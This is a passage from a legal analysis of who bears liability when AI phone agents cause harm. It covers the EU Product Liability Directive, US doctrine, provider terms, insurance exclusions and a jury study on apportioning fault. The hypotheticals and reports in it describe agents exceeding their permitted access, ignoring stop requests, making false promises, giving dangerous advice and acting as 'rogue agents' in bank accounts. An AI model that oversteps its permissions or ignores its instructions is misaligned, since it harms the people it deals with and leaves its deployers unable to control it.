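The definition also includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so it covers the solar seller, which built its agent but never sold it. The seller's first commercial use of the agent counts as "putting into service", so in the EU the injured customer can sue without proving that the seller was careless, as she would probably have to do in the United States. Digitalhandwerk's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), an article on an Austrian blog, concludes that a business does not become a manufacturer just by using software internally. That is right for a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but not necessarily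 for a business that builds its own tools.

It is less clear how much work counts as "developing" an agent. Writing the system prompt, choosing the tools and connecting a model to calling software seems enough. A seller that only enters its prices into a voice platform's ready-made agent has arguably developed nothing, in which case the platform would be the manufacturer.

The model is a component, which the directive defines as any tangible or intangible item that is part of a product or connected to it. The maker of a defective component is liable if it made the whole product defective. The seller is liable for that component too:

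| Company | Likely role | Liable when |
|---|---|---|
| Solar seller | Manufacturer of the agent | The agent is defective, even if the model is the cause |
| Model provider | Manufacturer of a component | The model is defective and makes the agent defective |
| Voice platform | Manufacturer of a component, or of the whole agent if it supplies a finished one | Its own product is defective |
| Company that brings a non-EU provider's model to the EU market | Importer | The model's provider would be liable |
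| Reseller | Distributor | It fails, within a month of the victim's request, to name its supplier or a liable company in the EU |

#### Companies that modify a model

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it to use, is treated as a manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they don't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

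If the solar seller downloads an open-weight model and trains it to stop refusing requests for repair advice, that would probably count as a substantial modification. The seller could escape liability as a modifier by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect, but this is difficult to prove for a neural network because further training can change weights throughout the model.

The directive treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A provider that offers fine-tuning through its own service has arguably done so. If so, it would find it harder to blame the seller's training than it would in the United States.

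The directive excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it cannot.

### Proving the defect

The customer has to show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. She doesn't need to propose a safer design, though she would in many US states. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, other products connected to it, and any ability to learn after release.

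Under one recital, a company that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Recitals guide judges but do not create rules, and this one appears in a passage about products that learn after release. A phone agent's model usually doesn't, because its weights stay the same until the provider replaces them. The provider could therefore argue that the model did not develop the behaviour after release. But that would mean the dangerous tendency was already present at release, which would also be a weak defence.

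According to the recitals, a company cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so a general warning in the provider's terms that agents may act unexpectedly would not make a dangerous agent safe. But the existence of a better version does not by itself prove a defect. If last month's model refused to give repair advice, the customer can use that as evidence, but she also needs other evidence.

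A claimant may also benefit from someone else's lawsuit. A court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one that was proven defective, a principle the Court of Justice applied to pacemakers in *Boston Scientific* (2015). The principle seems to suit models well, because every user of a given version gets the same weights, but it suits agents less well, because two companies can build very different agents on one model.

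#### Getting the evidence

The companies hold most of the evidence. If the customer presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession, as far as necessary and proportionate. That could include the call transcript, the provider's safety tests and a comparison of the old and new models. According to the recitals, defendants should compile new documents where necessary. Judges can protect trade secrets, and defendants can also demand evidence from the customer.

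Court-ordered disclosure is a bigger change in Europe than it would be in the United States, where claimants can already demand internal documents. Countries are introducing it differently. Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to compile new documents, while Finland's only lets them decide how the company presents existing ones, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy (2026). Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that nobody has defined "plausibility", so early cases may depend on how much a victim must know before seeing any documents.

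#### When a court presumes the rest

The customer still bears the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But in some situations the court presumes a defect or a causal link unless the defendant disproves it:

| What the customer shows | What the court presumes | In the inverter call |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The provider withholds its test results |
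| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule against this kind of risk | Defect | She would have to find a rule that covers phone agents |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | Defect | Arguable, since the agent sounded as if it was working |
| The product is defective and such defects typically cause this harm | Causation | Bad electrical advice typically leads to shocks |
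| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | She cannot explain why the model gave the advice |

The last row could matter most for AI. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. Suppose a claimant's evidence suggests a 60% chance that the model was defective. Many European courts normally require a high degree of probability, so the claimant would lose. Under the presumption, the claimant only has to show that a defect is "likely". The directive gives no percentage, but 60% should be enough, and the provider would then have to prove that its model was not defective.

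Companies worry that the presumptions reverse the burden of proof. Jones Day reports that Sweden reads them as a "de facto" reversal, although the EU's legislators apparently never intended one. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Finnish and Swedish drafts also use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance. The worry is somewhat overstated for an accident like this one, because a customer who shows only that she was hurt after talking to an AI agent has not shown that a defect is likely.

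### The defences

#### The defect appeared later

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the product was probably not defective when the manufacturer released it. This defence is reasonable for a ladder that somebody has left in the rain for five years, but much less so for software that the manufacturer keeps changing.

The directive therefore removes the defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it is able to supply updates. If a provider releases a safe model in December and an update makes it dangerous in January, the provider cannot escape liability by showing that the December version was safe. A provider that hosts its own model can always update it, so it will rarely be able to use this defence.

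The solar seller has almost the same problem, even though it didn't write the update. A manufacturer's control includes components and updates from other companies if it authorises or consents to them. A seller that connects its agent to a model name, knowing that the provider can assign a newer model to that name, has arguably consented to the newer model. The seller may have a good argument against the provider if the update broke its agent, but that argument doesn't defeat the customer's claim.

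The defence works better for open-weight models. If the seller removed a safeguard from its own copy without the provider's consent, the provider can try to prove that the original was sound and that it had no control over the change.

#### Nobody could have discovered the defect

The development-risk defence protects a company if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. This standard applies for as long as the company controls the product, so a provider that still hosts a model can lose the defence if researchers discover the problem a year after release.

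This defence is weaker for AI than it sounds, because a provider can test how its model responds to thousands of questions about electrical faults, even if it does not know how the model will answer a particular caller. A failure that more tests would have revealed was discoverable.

Member states may drop this defence under certain conditions. Finland, which has never had it, plans to keep excluding it. Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering, and Hungary restricts it for medicines.

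#### The other company's design was at fault

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The provider therefore has a good defence if the seller's prompt alone caused the dangerous advice, much as it would under the US component-parts rule. The seller has no such defence, because it is liable for the whole agent.

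### Who pays the customer first

If the seller and the provider are both liable, their liability is joint and several, so the customer can collect the full €100,000 from either. Whichever company pays can then seek a share from the other under national law. Neither a contract between the two companies nor her own contract for the panels can limit her claim.

A court can reduce her award if she was careless, for example by ignoring a "danger of death" label on the inverter, but not because a third party contributed to the damage. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product was released or last substantially modified.

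The directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small software maker's product into its own to agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that maker. This could help a start-up that makes speech software, but not a large model provider. The German and Slovak drafts left the rule out. The German government explained that ordinary contract law already allows such agreements.

### The losses that count

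Only natural persons can recover, and only for these types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything its owner uses only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes

Compensation covers the financial consequences of such damage, including lost income. Whether it also covers pain and suffering depends on national law. The old directive's €500 threshold for property damage is gone, so people can bring even small claims, such as for a broken phone. But pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would have to bear any resulting losses themselves.

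Acts (a) to (c) therefore fall almost entirely outside the directive, even though it classes the seller as a manufacturer and the provider as a component maker. The 600 people in (a) suffered annoyance, and one unwanted call is very unlikely to cause a medically recognised illness. They would have to rely on the EU's ePrivacy rules, which require prior consent for marketing calls by automated systems without human intervention. The 40 customers in (b) lost only money, so they would sue on their contracts or under national consumer law.

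The partner in (c) has the weakest case because it is a company, its $200,000 loss is purely financial, and the agent copied its records without destroying them. Even if the agent had wiped the records, the partner could not recover damages, because they were for professional use. If the records included private individuals' details, those people might have a claim under EU data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged.

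### The start date and the national laws

The new rules apply to products released or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text used 9 December, so neither directive would have applied to a product released on that date, because the old directive covers only products released before it. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published on 7 May, corrected the date.

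An agent that the solar seller put into service in the summer of 2026 stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it. That requirement is in the new directive's text, although Jones Day suggests that any update after the start date may bring a product under the directive. A routine bug fix should not count as a substantial modification, but a new model could well count if it makes the agent more dangerous and causes it to behave in ways its original risk assessment did not foresee. The provider's new model may also be a new product in its own right, so the provider and the seller could face different rules over the same call.

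Member states must have their laws in place by 9 December, and many were late. At least four had adopted theirs by early December. Hungary did so in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Digitalhandwerk. The Netherlands and Slovakia were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Austria had only a ministry draft, and on 4 December its parliament's website still showed no government bill. In August, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

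The delay matters to victims because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If the inverter call happened in a country that had not passed a new law, the customer would have to rely on the old one. Judges there must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the customer might have a claim against the state for missing the deadline.

### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission withdrew

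In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that product liability leaves out. It would have covered national claims based on fault, such as negligence, including claims by companies and claims for any kind of loss that national law compensates. It would have made fault easier to prove, but would not have introduced strict liability.

Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, broadly those that the EU's AI Act regulates most strictly. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care.

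Courts could also have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and its AI system's output. The claimant would first have had to prove a breach of a duty meant to prevent the damage, show that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and prove that the output caused the loss. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

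The proposal would have helped the partner in act (c) somewhat, though less than its supporters might suggest. A solar sales agent is probably not high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. The presumption might have helped if the seller had carelessly given the agent too much access. But if the seller's only fault was skipping a 200-conversation test with an 18% chance of revealing the problem, a judge might not have found it reasonably likely that the omission made a difference. The proposal also would not have changed national limits on claims for purely financial loss.

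The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October, according to Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*. In its work programme, the Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the text. The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

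#### The argument over bringing it back

Debate over AI liability rules resumed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She argued that if a phone charger explodes, people blame the manufacturer and do not call it innovative.

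Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on loosening the AI Act, replied that Europe needs less regulation. In her view, the act is already a full rulebook, and parts of it are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that the act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). The division does not follow party lines exactly, since Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right group, is among those who see gaps in the law.

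The new Product Liability Directive already covers an AI product that burns down a house, so Van Sparrentak's charger is a poor example. Her point about testing is stronger. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not claim under the directive even if OpenAI had already put the experimental models on the market.

Kokalari's answer is also incomplete, since the AI Act mainly lets authorities supervise and fine companies, and fines do not compensate victims. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

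A breach of the AI Act can still help a civil claim. It may trigger the presumption of defect if the duty was a safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and a national court may treat it as evidence of carelessness. However, many of the relevant duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that those for one large group of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027.

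## What provider contracts and insurance do with the risk

Product liability law in the United States or Europe gives the solar seller little chance of passing the $300,000 bill for act (a) to the model provider. The seller can still try to recover the money through its contracts and insurance. The 600 people it called never agreed to those contracts, so a clause that limits damages or requires arbitration affects only who ultimately bears the loss, not their claims.

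### What the standard terms provide

Small deployers usually accept a model provider's standard terms online, without negotiating. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, with OpenAI's *Business Terms* from 2023. OpenAI has since revised its terms, but the older version shows that a provider can offer customers somewhat more.

| Clause | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, 2023 |
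|---|---|---|
| Warranty (a promise about quality) | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Who checks the output | Customer | Customer |
| Most that either side owes the other | The last 12 months' fees | The last 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct |
| Provider indemnifies the customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
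| Customer indemnifies the provider for | Claims related to its inputs, or to breaches of the usage policy and some other rules | Claims related to its inputs, its applications or any use that breaks the agreement |
| Who obeys calling laws | Customer, as part of the laws on its use of the service | Customer, which may not use the service unlawfully |

In both contracts, the limit on damages does not apply to the indemnities, which could expose the customer to more risk than the provider. The provider indemnifies the customer against copyright and similar claims, which a phone agent seldom causes, while the customer indemnifies the provider against claims related to the customer's inputs. For the solar agent, those inputs would include the system prompt and whatever the homeowner said on the phone, so that indemnity could cover almost any claim about a call.

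Under Anthropic's version, the customer does not have to indemnify Anthropic to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violations of law or breach of the agreement. If a homeowner sued the provider over the 600 calls and lost, the seller would probably have to pay for the defence. If the homeowner won because the provider had broken telemarketing law, the seller could refuse to pay. It is less clear whether the seller could refuse if the provider was merely careless, because lawyers could argue over whether negligence is a "violation of law".

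Neither contract mentions the TCPA. Anthropic promises to obey the laws that apply to providing the service, and the customer promises to obey those that apply to using it, which clearly includes running a sales campaign. Voice platforms such as Retell AI explicitly make their customers responsible for consent. A seller that gets its model through such a platform may have no contract with the model provider. In that case, the provider's limit on damages may not bind the seller, but the seller also has no contractual claim against the provider and has to sue in negligence for a purely financial loss.

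OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, now make users of OpenAI's own agents, which it calls dots, and of "related agentic features" responsible for supervising the agents and for what they do. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, from a site that monitors companies' terms, dates this change to 30 September. The clause fits OpenAI's ready-made agents better than an agent that a solar company has built on OpenAI's model, though the older terms already made customers responsible for how they use the output. According to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, OpenAI still limits recovery to the past 12 months' payments and requires arbitration.

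Some clauses require more than telemarketing law does. OpenAI requires customers who use Prompt-to-Voice, which creates a synthetic voice from a written description, to disclose clearly that the speech is AI-generated. The FCC's rules don't require this. But only OpenAI can enforce the clause, so a homeowner who was fooled by the voice could not sue for a breach of it. Anthropic requires customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. If the homeowners count as users, the solar agent would need to give a similar warning during its sales pitch. The warning would be awkward for sales, but it would also make it less reasonable for the 40 customers in act (b) to have relied on the rebate.

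### What the seller could recover after a faulty update

Suppose the seller paid the provider $2,000 a month, or $24,000 over the past year, and then lost $300,000 because the updated model failed to record requests to stop. Under terms like Anthropic's, the seller's claim against the provider would face four obstacles.

The provider's indemnity doesn't cover the homeowners' claims because they don't involve intellectual property. The seller therefore has to show that the provider broke a promise or a legal duty. Under an "as is" clause, the provider promises hardly anything about quality. Under OpenAI's 2023 warranty, the seller could have argued that the model didn't behave as documented, but documentation rarely promises that a model will understand every phrasing of a request such as "take me off this".

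Anthropic's terms also exclude "consequential" and "indirect" damages. Lawyers usually distinguish these from direct loss, such as the difference between the value of the service the customer paid for and the service it got. Damages that the seller owes to strangers because a component failed look consequential, so an arbitrator might award a partial refund and nothing towards the $300,000. If the seller won this point too, it would meet the limit on damages:

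- Most it could recover: $24,000, or 8% of the bill
- Least it would have to bear itself: $300,000 − $24,000 = $276,000

The limit stays at $24,000 even if a court triples the damages to $900,000, because it is based on what the customer spends, while telemarketing damages grow with the number of people the agent calls. If the model costs 10 cents per call, the damages for one unlawful call are at least $500, or 5,000 times the fee. The seller would also have to bring the claim before an arbitrator in San Francisco, and the cost could easily consume most of the $24,000.

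Terms on updates give customers little protection. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires the company to email customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and gives them five business days to react. The update in act (a) would probably not trigger this duty, because the new model may be better overall and OpenAI can't warn customers about a fault it has not noticed.

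### When a court might not apply the terms

Anthropic's liability limit has no express exception for gross negligence (an extreme departure from ordinary care), but it applies only as far as the law permits. California law governs its contracts with US customers, and it does not let a company use a contract to avoid responsibility for its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also bars clauses that merely limit damages for willful injury. The rule does not bar limits on damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

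California courts also generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence. The leading case, *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), concerned a child who drowned at a city's summer camp, so its effect on a limit agreed between two businesses is less certain. The exception would seldom help the seller with unforeseen conduct, because a provider that released an update without noticing a fault was careless at most. The seller would have a much better argument if the provider had seen in its own tests that the new model ignored requests to stop and had released it without telling anyone.

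A court can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which roughly means one that is unreasonably one-sided and that the other side had no real choice but to accept. Businesses rarely win with this argument, but a California farming company did in *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982). It had bought a tomato-sorting machine that could not keep up with the harvest, and the manufacturer's printed form excluded both warranties and consequential damages. The appeals court refused to enforce either exclusion, citing the farming company's weak bargaining position and reasoning that only the manufacturer could have known that the machine was unsuitable.

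A small solar company could make nearly the same argument about a model it can't inspect. The provider would answer that the farmer bought a machine for one known purpose, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses the provider never hears about, and that the solar company could have tested the update. I expect most judges would side with the provider, since such limits are normal in software contracts between businesses.

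The EU's main directive on unfair terms protects only consumers. German courts also review standard terms between businesses and often strike out limits on liability for gross negligence. But Anthropic's terms specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin for customers in the European Economic Area, so a German solar company could not count on those rules. In the United States, Colorado bans certain indemnities outright.

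### Whether the risk is in the right place

Economists who defend such contracts argue that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The solar seller knows whom it is calling and why, and it can sample its transcripts for missed requests. The provider charges a hospital, a student and a telemarketer the same price. If it had to cover all their losses, it would charge everyone more, and careful customers would subsidise careless ones. A deployer that wants more protection can in principle get it by negotiating a different contract or buying insurance.

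This works for mistakes in the call list or the system prompt. It is less convincing for a fault in the model itself, which the provider can fix once for everybody. Suppose a faulty update costs 5,000 deployers $10,000 each, or $50 million in total, and $1 million of extra testing would have caught the fault. If the provider owes its customers almost nothing for the fault, its only reasons to pay for that testing are its reputation and its possible liability to outsiders. Each deployer could test the update separately, but 5,000 companies would then be looking for the same fault, most of them with less expertise than the provider.

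Small deployers also have little choice of contract terms. In March 2025, 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability, while only 17% of contracts promised that the product would match its documentation, according to findings that stateofai.pages.dev attributes to TermScout, a company that collects contract data, and Stanford's CodeX centre. The figures are second-hand, and limits this common could mean either that buyers have no bargaining power or that the limits suit most of them.

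Some evidence suggests that competition can improve the terms. At the end of 2023, Anthropic joined Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others in protecting business customers against copyright claims over AI output, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Large corporate customers worried about copyright risk, and providers understood it better than they did. The same is true of a model's tendency to ignore instructions, so providers could conceivably make a similar promise about agents, at least to big customers. That promise would be harder to price, because copyright claims depend mainly on how the provider trained its model, while a claim about an agent's conduct also depends on what the deployer told it to do.

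On 30 September 2026, Kovacs reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. Companies describe risks of this kind to investors so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't told. Such a warning admits no fault and gives customers no rights, but it helps explain the limits on damages in provider contracts, because a company that can't predict what courts will make it pay to outsiders has more reason to cap what it owes its customers.

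### Banks that refuse to pay for their customers' agents

In autumn 2026, several US banks used their own contracts to deal with AI agents that customers had let into their accounts. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, told investors on a 13 October call that the bank would not let in just any outside agent. "You don't want rogue agents," he said (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). Executives on the call also said customers could be liable if an agent using their login did something unwanted (EconoTimes, 2026, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*).

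JPMorgan put this into its terms on 27 October. Customers may not let third parties log in with their details, and those who let in an outside AI agent anyway accept all risks and losses, even if the agent does something nobody intended. Other banks followed, as described by Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid:

- **Citi** makes customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or somebody hacks it. The new terms don't apply to Citi's own agents.
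- **Wells Fargo** treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own, including those that exceed what the customer allowed. Customers must withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof and show it on request.

Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carried on. Under Wells Fargo's terms, customers remain responsible until the bank has been told, so that proof alone would not be enough.

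It is unclear how often agents misbehave in bank accounts. EconoTimes relays a report that major banks had found agents in customers' accounts, that some of the agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions, and that some had phoned the banks' call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

These terms have a stronger legal basis than anything the solar seller could use against the people it calls, because account holders have a contract with their bank, but they apply only as far as the law allows. The federal Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers, usually to $50 for a lost or stolen card if they report it within two business days. However, if a customer gave someone access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the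 bank that the person no longer has permission. Colliander notes that no court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person.

The banks' approach would also have helped the partner company in act (c). If it had let the seller's agent into its system on the condition that the seller pay for anything the agent did there, it could claim its $200,000 under the contract without having to prove carelessness or overcome the restrictions on purely financial loss. Companies that open their systems to other firms' agents have good reason to copy the clause.

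### Insurance

A standard US general liability policy covers injury to people, damage to property and certain wrongs such as libel or invasion of privacy. Telemarketing claims used to fit the last category, and businesses sometimes made their insurers pay for claims over junk faxes, so insurers rewrote their policies. The widely used 2013 industry form expressly excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged violation of the TCPA. Such a policy therefore usually covers neither the $300,000 in act (a) nor the cost of defending the lawsuit.

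Other business policies often have a similar exclusion or one with the same effect. In *Los Angeles Lakers v. Federal Insurance* (2017), a basketball fan had sued the team over an automated text message. The team's policy for directors and management excluded claims for invasion of privacy, and a divided Ninth Circuit held that a claim under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) is a privacy claim. Some insurers sell back limited cover, often only for legal costs.

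In *Standard Mutual v. Lay* (2013), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's fixed damages of $500 per violation are not a punishment, so companies can insure against them in Illinois. Coverage for tripled damages is more doubtful, particularly in California, where the law bars insurers from covering losses from a policyholder's willful acts.

Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, made three exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and privacy or advertising claims that arise from generative AI. Insurers choose whether to add them, so a deployer has to read its own policy at each renewal. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

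How much this matters depends on the kind of loss:

| Loss | General liability policy | Professional or cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 unwanted calls, act (a) | Excluded as a TCPA claim | Often excluded; sometimes limited cover for legal costs |
| 40 rebates, act (b) | Not covered, because the loss is financial | Perhaps for careless statements, but rarely for the price of keeping a promise |
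| Partner's records, act (c) | Not covered, because the loss is financial | The best chance, if the policy covers harm to other companies' systems |
| Electric shock in the inverter call | Covered, unless the policy excludes generative AI | Usually excluded as a physical injury |

So the AI exclusions change little for acts (a) to (c), which general liability policies mostly did not cover anyway. They matter most for the inverter call, where the seller could have to pay the injured customer's $100,000 itself.

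Specialist insurers have begun to fill some of these gaps. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that can pay if an AI system performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. This seems well suited to a faulty update, because the drop would be measurable if the solar agent recognised 98% of requests to stop when the insurer tested it and 85% after the update. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links its cover to an audit of the agent against a standard called AIUC-1.

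Deployers also need to check such policies for a TCPA exclusion, because cover for an agent's errors is of little use in act (a) if the policy excludes unlawful calls. An insurer may also require notice of major changes to the system, which is difficult for a seller to give when its model can change under the same name. Liability policies commonly exclude liability that a company has taken on by contract, so the seller's promise to indemnify its model provider may be uninsured even if the underlying accident is covered.

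Another reason for insurers to be cautious is that one model update can reach thousands of policyholders on the same day. Insurers can cover fires because few of their customers' buildings burn down at once. If the same fault cost 10,000 deployers $300,000 each, the losses would total $3 billion. An insurer that paid could normally take over its policyholders' claims against the provider, but it would be bound by their contracts with the provider. It could recover at most $24,000 from the solar seller's claim.

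## Dividing the bill after a judgment

Suppose the partner company in act (c) gets past the rules restricting claims for purely financial loss and proves that the solar seller, the model provider and the voice platform were all careless. The partner lost $200,000, and nobody can tell how much of the loss each company caused. In most US states, the jury gives each company a percentage of the fault. Here it assigns 60% to the seller for giving the agent too much access, 30% to the provider for an update that made the model worse at following restrictions, and 10% to the platform for selling a tool without access limits. The seller can pay only $40,000.

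### Who bears the share that the seller cannot pay

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, which is $120,000 for the seller, $60,000 for the provider and $20,000 for the platform. The partner collects $40,000 from the seller and the full shares of the other two, for a total of $120,000, and bears the missing $80,000 itself.

Under joint and several liability, the partner can collect the full $200,000 from any one of the three, and would probably choose the provider, which has the most money. The provider can then claim contribution from the other two, but the seller still has only $40,000, so somebody has to absorb the same $80,000.

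If the provider alone covers the $80,000 gap left by the insolvent company, it pays $140,000 in total. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed these rules for an experiment on AI and juries, courts and legislatures more often divide such a gap among the solvent companies in proportion to their fault. In one of their examples, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court divided the loss as though the insolvent party had never taken part, so shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. The provider in act (c) is three times as much at fault as the platform, so it would cover $60,000 of the gap and the platform $20,000.

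| Who ends up paying | Several liability | Joint and several, gap shared by fault | Joint and several, provider bears the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller (60% at fault) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Provider (30%) | $60,000 | $120,000 | $140,000 |
| Platform (10%) | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Partner's unpaid loss | $80,000 | $0 | $0 |

The argument for joint and several liability is that the partner did nothing wrong, while each of the three companies helped cause the whole loss. The provider and the platform also chose to do business with the seller and could have required it to carry insurance. The objection is that a provider with thousands of small customers would become the guarantor of all of them, because an indemnity from an insolvent customer is worth little.

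California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as the partner's, but not for pain and suffering. Some other states apply it only to a defendant with more than half of the fault. That compromise would not help the partner, because the only company above the threshold has run out of money.

The partner's own carelessness can also reduce its award. If the jury put 20% of the fault on the partner for protecting its system badly, most states would cut the $200,000 to $160,000. Many of those states would award nothing if the partner's share reached 50% or 51%, and a few other states would award nothing if the partner was at fault at all.

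### What jurors do with the AI's share of the blame

These rules turn percentages into dollars, but no formula produces the percentages. Jurors may also want to blame the AI agent, which cannot be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame with 199 US participants, whom they recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, such as a leaked manuscript or an AI system's deletion of business data, in three phases:

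1. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. They then divided the fault among the other three.
3. They learned the rules on who pays, saw on a live calculator what their percentages meant in dollars, and divided the fault again.

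In the first phase, 36% of participants put some of the fault on the AI itself in at least one accident. This produced 97 judgments that blamed the AI, about a quarter of the total. How often that blame later "leaked" to the victim or the user depends on where it should have gone. Three participants who gave identical first answers about the leaked manuscript illustrate the problem:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
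|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. If that was the right division for everyone, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments, or 73%. Participant B scaled up the other three shares until they added up to 100%. If that is acceptable, only answers like participant C's count as leaks, and they made up 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%, after excluding two judgments that blamed only the AI. Out of all the judgments in the experiment, the rates are about 18% and 7%.

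The 73% figure rests on the assumption that a deployer should answer for its AI as an employer does for an employee. Employers do take on their employees' shares of fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury assigned 45% of the fault to an employer and 19% to its employee, and the court held the employer responsible for 64%. But no court has extended this rule to AI, so the 27% is better evidence that people shift blame onto victims and users. Even that figure may include changes people would have made anyway, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list.

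Small shifts in blame can be expensive for a victim. If five percentage points of the AI's blame moved to the partner in act (c), the partner would lose $10,000 in most states, and the whole $200,000 in a state where any fault by the victim bars the claim.

The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust their findings once they knew the financial consequences, and they rarely did. Of 258 judgments, 10 moved across a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had learned rules without thresholds. One juror raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the level that triggered joint and several liability. The juror justified this by assuming that the deployer had given assurances about data safety, which were not in the scenario.

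Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could introduce joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI without tempting many jurors to invent fault. This would protect victims when the user has no money, but not when jurors move the AI's blame onto the victim alone, as happened in 23 of the 97 judgments.

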